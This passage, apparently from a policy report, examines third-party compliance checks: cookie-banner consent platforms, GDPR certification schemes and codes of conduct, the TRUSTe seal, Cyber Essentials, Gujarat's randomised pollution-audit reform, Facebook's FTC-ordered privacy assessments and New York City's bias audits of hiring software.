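Newer banners can also discourage refusal in ways that a check for a reject button would miss. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, analysed 838 banners on EU websites in 2025 with a detection tool:

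- On 61%, rejecting took more clicks than accepting, or the banner offered no way to reject.
- On 42%, the tool found no way to withdraw consent.
- On 8%, visitors had to pay if they wanted to refuse tracking.

These figures should be read with caution because the tool relied heavily on keyword lists and could miss a withdrawal link with unusual wording. It also detected no banners with a highlighted accept button or with options switched on in advance, although Nouwens and colleagues had found thousands of both a year earlier. Some sites do charge users who refuse, especially in Germany, where Nouwens and colleagues saw this on 2.28% of banners. The EDPB has said that this model "should not be the way forward".

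### Who is responsible for the shared framework

When a consent signal goes wrong, the website, the CMP, the advertiser and the author of the technical standard can each blame another. Courts have begun to settle the legal position of the standard's author. IAB Europe long maintained that it only published the standard and was not a controller. The Belgian data protection authority rejected that view in February 2022 and fined IAB Europe €250,000. IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which asked the CJEU for guidance.

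In March 2024 the CJEU held that the string recording a visitor's choices is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that IAB Europe was a joint controller, meaning it shared responsibility for deciding why and how others used these data. This was so even without access to the data, because IAB Europe's rules and technical specifications influenced how websites, CMPs and advertisers handled visitors' choices. But the Court added that joint responsibility for the string does not automatically extend to what companies do afterwards, such as targeting advertisements.

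In May 2025, the Market Court annulled the Belgian authority's decision on procedural grounds, but it upheld the fine and confirmed that IAB Europe was a joint controller for the string. It did not hold IAB Europe responsible for the advertising that follows.

The rulings concern the organisation that wrote the framework and do not decide whether CMPs are controllers, but they weaken the argument that a company cannot be a controller if it only supplies the tools. Nouwens and colleagues argue that many CMPs share responsibility with the website, for example when they sort trackers into categories or fill in the list of advertising companies themselves. A company that manages a site's consent for a monthly fee may have a different legal status from a volunteer who publishes a free script. Even a CMP that is only a processor must warn its customer if an instruction appears to break the law.

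Authorities have a practical reason to look at suppliers because one supplier's decision affects thousands of sites. The three largest CMPs provided 42,752 of the banners that Nouwens and colleagues examined, and 8,259 of those passed. If all three had matched Shopify's 65% pass rate, about 19,500 more banners would have passed, and the overall rate would have been 27% instead of 15%. This assumes that every owner would have kept the better settings, and some would not have. But reaching the same number of sites through individual complaints would take noyb about 39 campaigns the size of its first, even if every owner complied fully.

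Dimova and colleagues also want more supervision of CMPs, although they think owners brought about most of the improvement so far. They also favour Article 88b of the proposed Digital Omnibus, which would give legal force to a standard consent signal that a browser could send. People could then state their choice once, and suppliers would have less room to design banners that wear them down. Advertising companies would still have to receive and obey the signal. On most of the framework sites that Kancherla and colleagues tested, at least one company never received the visitor's withdrawal of consent.

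## GDPR certificates and codes of conduct

A salon owner who cannot judge a privacy consultant, or a website owner who cannot judge a consent platform, could rely on an expert who has already checked the provider. Under the GDPR, an accredited certifier can certify a particular use of data, and a monitoring body can check compliance with a trade's code of conduct. Both need approval from a data protection authority. Some consultancies have given clients worthless "certificates of compliance" without such approval.

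### How a certificate works

The rules are in Articles 40 to 43 of the GDPR, part of *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*. Certification is voluntary. A payroll company that wants to reassure employers about its handling of staff data would rely on a chain of approvals:

1. A scheme owner, such as an audit firm, writes criteria that turn the law into requirements a certifier can check. The national data protection authority approves them for use in its country. If the EDPB approves them, the certificate counts as a European Data Protection Seal throughout the EU.
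2. The authority or the national accreditation body accredits a certifier for up to five years. The certifier must show that it is independent, understands data protection and has no conflict of interest.
3. The payroll company applies and gives the certifier access to its processing.
4. If the processing meets the criteria, the certifier issues a certificate for up to three years and gives the authority its reasons.
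5. The certifier reviews the processing periodically, and must withdraw the certificate if it no longer meets the criteria.

A GDPR certificate for payroll processing covers only that processing, so a company could send unlawful marketing emails and still hold a valid certificate.

Under Article 42, a certificate does not reduce the company's legal responsibility or limit the authority's powers. It is one of eleven factors that Article 83 lists for an authority to weigh when considering a fine. An authority can also revoke a certifier's accreditation or fine the certifier for breaching its own duties. Spain's zero-cost consultancies faced no comparable penalty under data protection law for bad advice.

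### Luxembourg's scheme and Europrivacy

Luxembourg has two schemes with very different designs. Its data protection authority, the CNPD, wrote GDPR-CARPA itself and built it on ISAE 3000, an international standard that auditors use for work other than financial audits. A private body, the European Centre for Certification and Privacy, owns Europrivacy, which became the first European Data Protection Seal in October 2022.

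| | GDPR-CARPA | Europrivacy |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | The CNPD | A private certification centre |
| Who can apply | Organisations established in Luxembourg | Since April 2026, organisations anywhere that are subject to the GDPR |
| Method | Audit opinion under an assurance standard | Core criteria, plus checks of technical and organisational measures |
| Main exclusions | Services aimed at children under 16, joint controllers, most data on criminal convictions, organisations without a data protection officer | Genetic data in the original version |

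GDPR-CARPA's auditors test whether safeguards worked over a period of time. If staff must delete former customers' records, for example, an auditor could sample customers who left over several months and check whether their records are gone. This gives evidence of what staff did, which reading the deletion policy would not. The scheme also depends on another compliance intermediary, because only organisations that have officially appointed a data protection officer can apply.

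Europrivacy's advantage is its reach. Two opinions dated 16 April 2026, listed in the EDPB's *Certification*, extend the scheme. One opens it to organisations outside Europe that are subject to the GDPR, for example because they sell to people in the EU. The other approves a version for data transfers out of the European Economic Area, which the GDPR restricts. An Indian call centre could use that version to help show that it protects its European clients' data, if it also makes binding and enforceable commitments.

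The transfer version requires a certified importer to appoint a data protection officer, assess the risks of the transfer, and suspend transfers if it can no longer meet the criteria, according to National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers*. Europrivacy's *Major Change in International Data Transfers* (2026), a press release from the scheme's owner, calls the change good news for individuals and reports that early adopters reduced their risks and costs, but it gives no figures. In the same release, Luxembourg's data protection commissioner welcomed certification on the condition that it comes with "strong safeguards and effective oversight".

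### How many schemes, and how many certificates

The EDPB's public register of approved schemes, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had 17 entries in August 2026, but some were new versions of the same scheme and others were national requirements for accrediting certifiers. The entries cover at least ten different schemes, from Germany, Austria, Luxembourg, France and the Netherlands. Three of these schemes have a version with a European seal. CNIL's *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), a map from January, also shows a scheme for human resources data, and certificates under French law for data protection officers and training providers.

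There are also few certifiers, at least in Luxembourg. On 13 February 2026 the CNPD (2026) accredited HACA Partners for five years to issue Europrivacy certificates in every EU and EEA country. It had accredited one other company for Europrivacy, in October 2025, and three for GDPR-CARPA.

None of these figures is a count of certificates. The EDPB's register lists schemes but not the organisations that hold certificates under them. Europrivacy has its own registry, and its certificates are valid only once they appear there, but visitors must type at least three characters to search it. The page shows a total of zero before a search only because the form is empty. The small number of schemes and certifiers suggests that certificates are rare, but one busy certifier could issue hundreds.

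### Why firms have had little reason to apply

For years, firms had no GDPR certificate to apply for. The EDPB published its opinion on GDPR-CARPA's criteria in February 2022, more than three and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. Once a scheme's criteria are approved, a certifier still needs accreditation for that scheme. In Luxembourg, the first accreditation for Europrivacy came three years after the scheme's approval.

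Cost is another obstacle. According to the EDPB's *GDPR certification* (2026), a factsheet that promotes certification to organisations, each certifier sets its own price based on the organisation's size, the complexity of its processing and the scope of the certificate. The applicant usually pays for the first assessment, the certificate and later audits. Its staff also have to spend time gathering evidence and fixing any problems the certifier finds.

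The legal reward is modest by comparison. Suppose that a company has a 1% chance of a €500,000 fine over three years, and that a certificate would reduce the fine by a fifth:

expected saving = 0.01 × €500,000 × 0.2 = €1,000

These numbers are invented, but a thorough assessment by outside experts could easily cost more than €1,000. The company would then need another reason to apply, such as winning customers or finding faults before they cause harm. *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms*, a study of Articles 42 and 43 for the European Commission, lists economic considerations, quality, endorsement by authorities and reputation as the factors that influence uptake.

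Customer demand is probably the better reason to buy a certificate. A hospital that stores patient records with a cloud company must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, and the GDPR lets the processor use a certificate as part of the evidence. Two of the ten schemes, EuroPriSe and the German scheme AUDITOR, are aimed at processors. Small firms such as hair salons most need help judging their own compliance, but they have the least reason to buy a certificate because their customers are unlikely to ask for one.

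### Codes of conduct and who polices them

A code of conduct can let a whole trade share the cost of interpreting the law. A trade association drafts rules for its members' typical problems, such as how long credit agencies may keep records of debts, and a data protection authority approves them. If the code covers several member states, the EDPB must give its opinion before approval. An accredited body must monitor private firms that join. It checks whether they follow the code, handles complaints, and can suspend or exclude members. As with certificates, joining a code doesn't change a firm's legal responsibility, but it is one factor authorities consider when deciding on a fine.

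Codes were also slow to appear. In April 2019, DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, complained in its *Response to public consultation on draft EDPB Guidelines on codes of conduct* (2019) that no EU-wide code existed and that the few national ones fragmented the market. It had an interest in easier approval, but its point about the small number of codes was fair. In 2024 the European Commission counted two EU-wide codes and six national ones.

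More recent lists name more codes than the Commission counted. Between June and August 2026, EDPB's *Codes of conduct*, the register of approved codes, showed at least 27 different codes, three of them EU-wide. CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct*, a map from April 2026, shows 21, including three Spanish codes and three under French lead. Neither list is complete, since together they name at least 30. The Commission's figure may be lower because of different counting rules as well as later growth, so the difference doesn't reliably show how fast codes have spread.

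The EU-wide codes cover cloud services and clinical research, where firms work for business clients in many countries. The national codes range from Polish opinion polling to the records of Danish parish councils. Arrangements for monitoring them vary just as much:

| Who monitors | Examples from the register |
|---|---|
| The code's owner, or a body within it | The EU Cloud Code of Conduct; the EUCROF code for clinical research; Spain's advertising code; the Dutch code for energy networks |
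| One outside company | KPMG Advisory for Polish hospitals; TIGGES DCO for German credit agencies |
| Several outside companies | EY CertifyPoint, France's LNE and Bureau Veritas Italia for the CISPE cloud code |
| No monitoring body | German notaries, because they are public bodies |

An association's own monitor knows the trade, but the association depends on the members it may have to exclude. An outside company is more independent of those members, but if they can choose between several monitors, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. Abbott and colleagues describe this kind of capture. Accreditation should limit both problems, because the authority must be satisfied that a monitor is independent, and it can revoke the accreditation of one that fails to act.

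The register does not record how many firms have joined each code, how many complaints the monitors have received, or how many members they have excluded. Although the authority accredited the monitors of Italy's codes on job agencies and telemarketing in early 2024, the register still listed the monitors' websites as under construction in 2026. Those entries may be out of date, but a job seeker who wanted to complain would not learn from the register where to do so.

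### Is certified processing safer?

The EDPB's factsheet presents certification as a way to build trust, manage risk and show due diligence. Neither the factsheet nor the scheme registers contain data on whether certified organisations have fewer breaches, delete data more reliably or answer people's requests better than similar organisations without a certificate. This evidence therefore does not establish whether a GDPR certificate makes people's data safer.

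Certification could help even if few firms buy a certificate, because developers could follow the published requirements without applying for one. *Certification as guidance for data protection by design* (2023) examines approved schemes and proposes that their requirements can show controllers what "data protection by design" involves in practice. Waldman had criticised the law as vague on that point. This benefit depends on developers using the requirements, and the paper does not measure whether they do.

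Two schemes outside the GDPR have at least some evidence on behaviour or harm.

### The TRUSTe seal and adverse selection

TRUSTe was an American company that let websites display a privacy seal if they met its standards and paid a fee. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others. (He is not Lauren Edelman, the sociologist who studied symbolic compliance.) His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites for junk mail and spyware. Its software signed up at each site with a new email address to count the junk mail that followed, and installed downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he served on the company's advisory board.

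Among roughly half a million popular sites, the results were as follows:

| | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine, a stricter privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A visitor who saw the TRUSTe seal should have trusted the site less. Edelman uses Bayes' rule, which says how new evidence should change a probability, to show when a seal is good news. It has to be more common among trustworthy sites than among untrustworthy ones:

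P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe the opposite was true:

- Trustworthy sites with the seal: 874 of 516,183, or 0.17%
- Untrustworthy sites with the seal: 50 of 13,198, or 0.38%

An untrustworthy site was therefore more than twice as likely to have the seal. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that an offer attracts the customers who make it less valuable. A site that plans to send hundreds of junk emails needs a reassuring logo more than a well-known shop does, and it could get one because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. The pattern remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

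TRUSTe had little financial reason to be stricter, because it earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing when it refused one. Edelman cites a company fact sheet that reported only two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices or privacy statement.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Those figures are compatible with Edelman's, because a bad site might improve a little to get the seal and still be worse than the average site without one. Edelman's comparison shows that the seal was a poor guide for consumers, but it doesn't show whether certification made the sites that bought it better or worse.

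His test also went beyond what TRUSTe had promised to check. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow them and still fail the test. That is a reasonable defence of TRUSTe, but the seal could still mislead visitors, many of whom probably took it as a general sign of honesty.

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The commission alleged that TRUSTe had told consumers it rechecked certified sites every year, but had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013.

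BBBOnLine did better, perhaps because it evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to join a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, a business association. The evidence that it did better is thin. If its 287 sites had been no better than average, about seven would have been untrustworthy, but there would still have been about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer. The scheme also stayed small, reporting 631 certificates in all. It built up a backlog of applicants and later closed to new ones.

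The GDPR addresses several of TRUSTe's weaknesses. A public authority approves the criteria, certifiers need accreditation, and certificates expire. But the certified company still pays the certifier, and the careful checks that make a certificate informative also make it slow and expensive to get. The GDPR's schemes look more like BBBOnLine than TRUSTe in this respect, which may improve their quality but reduce their uptake.

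### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, is much narrower than a GDPR certificate. It covers five technical controls against common attacks from the internet:

- firewalls that block unnecessary connections
- secure settings on computers and other devices
- user accounts that give people only the access they need
- protection against malicious software
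- prompt security updates

For the basic certificate, an organisation completes an online assessment, its board signs it off, and an outside certification body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last one year.

Cyber Essentials certificates are far easier to count. Certifiers issued 37,298 basic and 11,950 Plus certificates between April 2024 and March 2025, according to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials brochure*. However, The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held one at the end of February 2024.

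Customer demand explains much of the uptake. The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) surveyed 606 current and former users. The most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it. Users said that a third of all the contracts they had signed in the previous year required a certificate. More organisations would probably get a GDPR certificate too if public buyers required one.

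The best-known evidence that the scheme works is about insurance claims. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W of the National Cyber Security Centre reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. According to an earlier figure, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy.

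Insurance claims measure harm more directly than anything the GDPR schemes have published, but the comparison has a serious selection problem, because certificate holders may well have already been more careful. Most holders told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very likely have put the controls in place anyway, though the evaluators suspected some overconfidence.

Differences in insurance could widen the gap. Eligible organisations with a turnover under £20 million get £25,000 of cover at no extra cost, while firms that buy a policy separately may do so because they expect to need it. Some certificate holders also had larger policies elsewhere and might claim on those instead. Anne W's article does not give the number of claims or describe the uncertified firms, so readers cannot tell how much these differences matter.

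Selection can also make the scheme look worse if incidents prompt firms to get certified. The *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, a British study that follows the same organisations over time, found that those that had suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to improve their use of the five controls afterwards. Organisations that got certified only to win a contract are also less likely to have been unusually careful. The 92% figure is probably still biased in the scheme's favour, but the size of the bias can't be calculated from the published numbers.

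The evidence for the controls is better than the evidence for the certificate. Pye Tait Consulting cite a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the five controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, while none were mitigated without them. An organisation that applies the controls should therefore be safer from simple attacks. The certificate adds value if it leads organisations to apply controls they would otherwise have neglected. One certified manufacturer, Marl International, found that it already had around 90% of the basic requirements in place, but the outside assessment for the Plus certificate uncovered faults it could then fix.

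Of 315 organisations using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% said they had seen fewer incidents since doing so, 35% said they had not and 57% could not tell. A fairer test would compare suppliers that suddenly needed a certificate under the government's contract rules with similar suppliers that did not. Researchers could scan both groups for missing security updates before and after the requirement began.

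The scheme's narrowness suits that kind of test, because an outsider can check whether an update is missing. Broader certification can miss such gaps. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but had no Cyber Essentials certificate, and 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but a certificate for good management evidently does not guarantee secure computers, and buyers of the newer certificates for AI management should not assume that it guarantees a safe AI system.

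## Auditors paid by the firm they audit: Gujarat's factories and Facebook

TRUSTe's seal was a poor guide to which websites were honest, but dishonest sites also had more reason to apply for it, so this doesn't prove that checkers go easy on the firms that pay them. No published study appears to have randomly assigned certifiers, consultants or data protection officers to organisations under the GDPR. The best causal evidence on how to pay and check auditors comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

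### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

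The scheme had safeguards much like the GDPR's rules for certifiers. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. The industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits scrapped, arguing that nobody acted on them.

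The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 of them under the old system and put 233 under a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not where it would happen.
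4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what plants emitted in both groups.

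### False reports and real pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, the fine solids in boiler smoke. The re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

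The gap was smaller across all pollutants, but still large:

- Old system: auditors reported compliance 28.8 percentage points more often than the re-checks did
- New system: 28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 points more often
- Reduction in false reports of compliance: 23.4 ÷ 28.8 ≈ 81%

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore came from firms changing their behaviour, not from more honest firms joining the experiment.

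About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. No study of a GDPR intermediary has measured a comparable outcome.

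The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Pollution fell without a clear rise in compliance because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which started far above the limit. Better audits worked because the regulator was ready to punish the violations they revealed, and the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Closure warnings and power cuts made up more than 70% of the regulator's actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of its actions against plants less than 50% above it.

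The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the high readings are genuine, since those plants had a record of violations. The experiment also lasted only two years, and they warn that in the long run the people doing the re-checks might collude with the auditors.

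### Which change made the difference

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and they probably depended on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could have collected the higher fee and continued to invent numbers. If plants had chosen their own auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business.

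There are some hints about the accuracy bonus. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the bonus started for everyone at once, so something else may have changed at the same time. Nor was the bonus large enough to explain honest reporting by itself:

- Cost of dropping from the highest pay band to the lowest: 52,500 − 35,000 = 17,500 rupees per audit
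- Saving from skipping the visits and laboratory tests, on the researchers' estimate: about 26,000 rupees per audit

An auditor who cared only about that year's income would have skipped the work. Auditors had also reported more pollution under the new system in the first year, before the bonus existed. Fear of losing future work or certification probably mattered too.

More inspection alone seems to do little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a parallel experiment that doubled the rate of the regulator's own inspections at one group of plants and spread the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, which the researchers attribute to poor targeting. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it visits half of them less than once a year and the ones it expects to be dirtiest up to ten times. The researchers estimate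 from simulations that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would.

The audit reform barely raised compliance either, so the two experiments are closer than they look. But random checks affect auditors more than they affect plants. A random inspection mainly affects the plant that receives it. An auditor who knows that one reading in five will be re-checked, but not which one, has a reason to be careful with all of them.

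### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook shows what can happen when a company chooses its own privacy assessor. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises. The settlement required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and obtain an independent audit of it every two years for twenty years (FTC 2012). The FTC had a say in approving the auditor, but Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald. When the FTC had questions about the 2015 assessment, PwC addressed its answers to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook (2015) passed them on to the FTC.

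In an April 2017 report covering the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". During that period, in December 2015, Facebook's executives had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misappropriated users' data. The public version of the report is heavily redacted, and CBS News could not tell from it whether Facebook had told PwC about this.

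PwC could reach its conclusion without examining what had happened to those users' data. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that Facebook and Google both picked a type of audit called an attestation, which starts from statements by the company's own management. In Facebook's case it worked like this:

1. Management described the privacy programme in nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, such as training for new employees.
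2. PwC tested whether the controls operated as described.
3. PwC gave its opinion on whether the programme was effective, judged by the criteria management had written.

PwC did run tests, but Facebook had decided what there was to test. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to a high jump over a bar that the athlete designed. In an example she cites, an assessor might confirm that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas a stricter auditor would try to set a weak one. Gray worked from redacted reports, so PwC may have done more than she could see. However, MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports that the professional standard PwC used required only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, and that written policies often counted as evidence.

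The company could also change the test. Facebook had given phone makers such as BlackBerry access to users' data. In its first assessment, in 2013, PwC found "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether these companies followed its rules, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). Facebook then replaced the control with one that only required phone makers to agree to its data use policy, and PwC found no exceptions in later tests.

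PwC's assessment also excluded businesses that Facebook had bought but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. PwC said this followed from the FTC's order, which required a privacy programme only for Facebook itself.

An assessor paid by the FTC could have reached the same conclusion if it had applied the same criteria, so we cannot conclude from the Facebook case that the payment arrangement was to blame. Google's experience suggests that the method was at least part of the problem. PwC gave Google's privacy programme a positive report in 2012, and the FTC sued Google that year after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that it had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. Press reports also prompted the FTC's investigation of Facebook over Cambridge Analytica. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it negotiated the settlements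 with Google and Facebook, told MLex that "we probably would write them differently" now.

### What the 2019 settlement changed

The FTC's July 2019 settlement with Facebook included a $5 billion civil penalty and new rules for assessments (FTC, 2019). The rules took effect through the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

| Problem with the earlier assessments | Rule in the new order |
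|---|---|
| Facebook chose the assessor | Facebook still does, but a committee of independent directors and the FTC must both approve the choice, and removing the assessor needs the committee's majority |
| Conclusions started from management's assertions | No finding may rely primarily on them, and the assessor must list its evidence and explain why it is sufficient |
| Facebook's own criteria defined the programme | The order lists what the programme must contain, and the assessor must judge each part and identify gaps |
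| PwC may not have known about Cambridge Analytica | Facebook must tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside company misused the data of 500 or more users |
| Independently run businesses were outside the scope | The programme and its assessments also cover WhatsApp |

The assessor must also meet the independent directors every quarter without managers present, and cannot withhold documents from the FTC as confidential. The rule on reporting misuse may be the most useful of these changes. If it had applied in December 2015, Facebook would have had to tell PwC and the FTC about Cambridge Analytica within 30 days of confirming the misuse.

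Commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against the settlement. In his dissent (FTC, 2019), he objected that Facebook could still decide how much information to collect and what to do with it, "as long as it creates a paper trail". The order does limit some uses of data, including facial recognition and phone numbers that users gave for security. But Facebook still makes its own decisions about most new products, provided it assesses the privacy risks and documents each decision. A stricter assessor can establish whether Facebook followed that procedure, but Facebook may follow it and still approve a harmful product.

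Early reports under the new order were much more critical than PwC's 2017 opinion. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the assessor called the framework appropriately comprehensive but found significant "gaps and weaknesses". The new evidence rules may explain the difference, but any assessor would expect to find faults in a programme that had just been rebuilt. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, wrote that the settlement had improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy. Neither Protti nor MLex shows whether companies misused fewer people's data afterwards.

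The assessments are due every two years until 2040 unless the FTC changes the order. The agency has issued a decision on its authority to change the order, according to the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025).

### Duties that nobody can measure twice

The new order makes it harder for Facebook's management to control the assessor, but it leaves out the main features of the Gujarat reform. Nobody assigns the assessor at random, and no second team repeats a sample of its tests. Whether regulators could add re-checks depends on the duty:

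| Duty | Could a second team repeat the check? |
|---|---|
| Keep particulate matter below a limit | Yes, with the same equipment at the same chimney |
| Set no advertising cookies after a visitor refuses | Yes, by loading the site again, though its code may have changed |
| Delete a former customer's data | Partly, with test accounts and access to the backups |
| Stop outside developers from misusing data | Rarely, because the data have left the company |
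| Keep an AI system's error rate below a limit | Yes, with the same version of the system and the same test data |
| Weigh the risks of a new product or AI system properly | No, because two competent people may disagree |

Cost is part of the difficulty. An audit in Gujarat cost about $900, while an FTC official quoted by Gray expected one under the Facebook and Google orders to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If an assessment costs $500,000, repeating a fifth of the work would add $100,000. A company that could pay a $5 billion penalty could easily afford that, but a small firm could not.

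Disagreement is a harder problem. When two laboratories get very different measurements of the same smoke, at least one has probably made a mistake, but two honest and careful privacy experts may disagree about whether a company weighed its risks properly. Paying privacy auditors to match a second opinion would encourage them to guess that opinion, which could make audits more uniform without making them more accurate.

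Random assignment would also be harder at Facebook. The researchers in Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms to assign to hundreds of fairly similar plants. Few firms could audit Facebook, and a new one would need months to learn its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex clients, so that the company would not choose its auditor and a new auditor would not have to start afresh every year.

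For some duties, a planted fault could replace the second measurement. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could have a test app on a social network break the data-sharing rules, using only invented user profiles, and see whether the assessor noticed. It could do the same with an AI system by adding a known flaw to a copy kept for testing. An auditor who missed the planted fault would struggle to defend a clean report, though one who found it might still miss others.

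## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Hiring software is better suited to outside audits than Facebook's privacy programme was, because a second auditor can repeat the same calculation on the same applicants. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to enforce a law requiring bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city did little to check the audits, so the law, Local Law 144, is a direct test of what third-party AI audits achieve when enforcement is weak.

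### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to assess people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), official guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), this includes early screening but not searches for people who might apply. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's 2023 rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

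- relies on the software's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's opinion

An employer that uses such a tool to fill a job at a New York office must make sure an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation, such as one for a disability, but the employer does not have to offer everyone a human alternative.

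These duties fall on the employer, not the software vendor. Auditors may not work for either company, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. Unlike the GDPR's certifiers, they need no official approval. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, and then compares the groups:

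impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 40 of the men and 30 of the women:

- Men: 40% ÷ 40% = 1
- Women: 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

Auditors do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory, though this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not a legal definition. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so this employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the software. Anti-discrimination laws would still apply, and a rejected candidate could cite the audit in court.

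Many tools give candidates a score instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which may hide a gap higher up. Suppose that a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the employer interviews only the top 20:

- Above the median: 52 men and 48 women, an impact ratio of 0.92
- In the top 20: 14 men and 6 women, an impact ratio of 0.43

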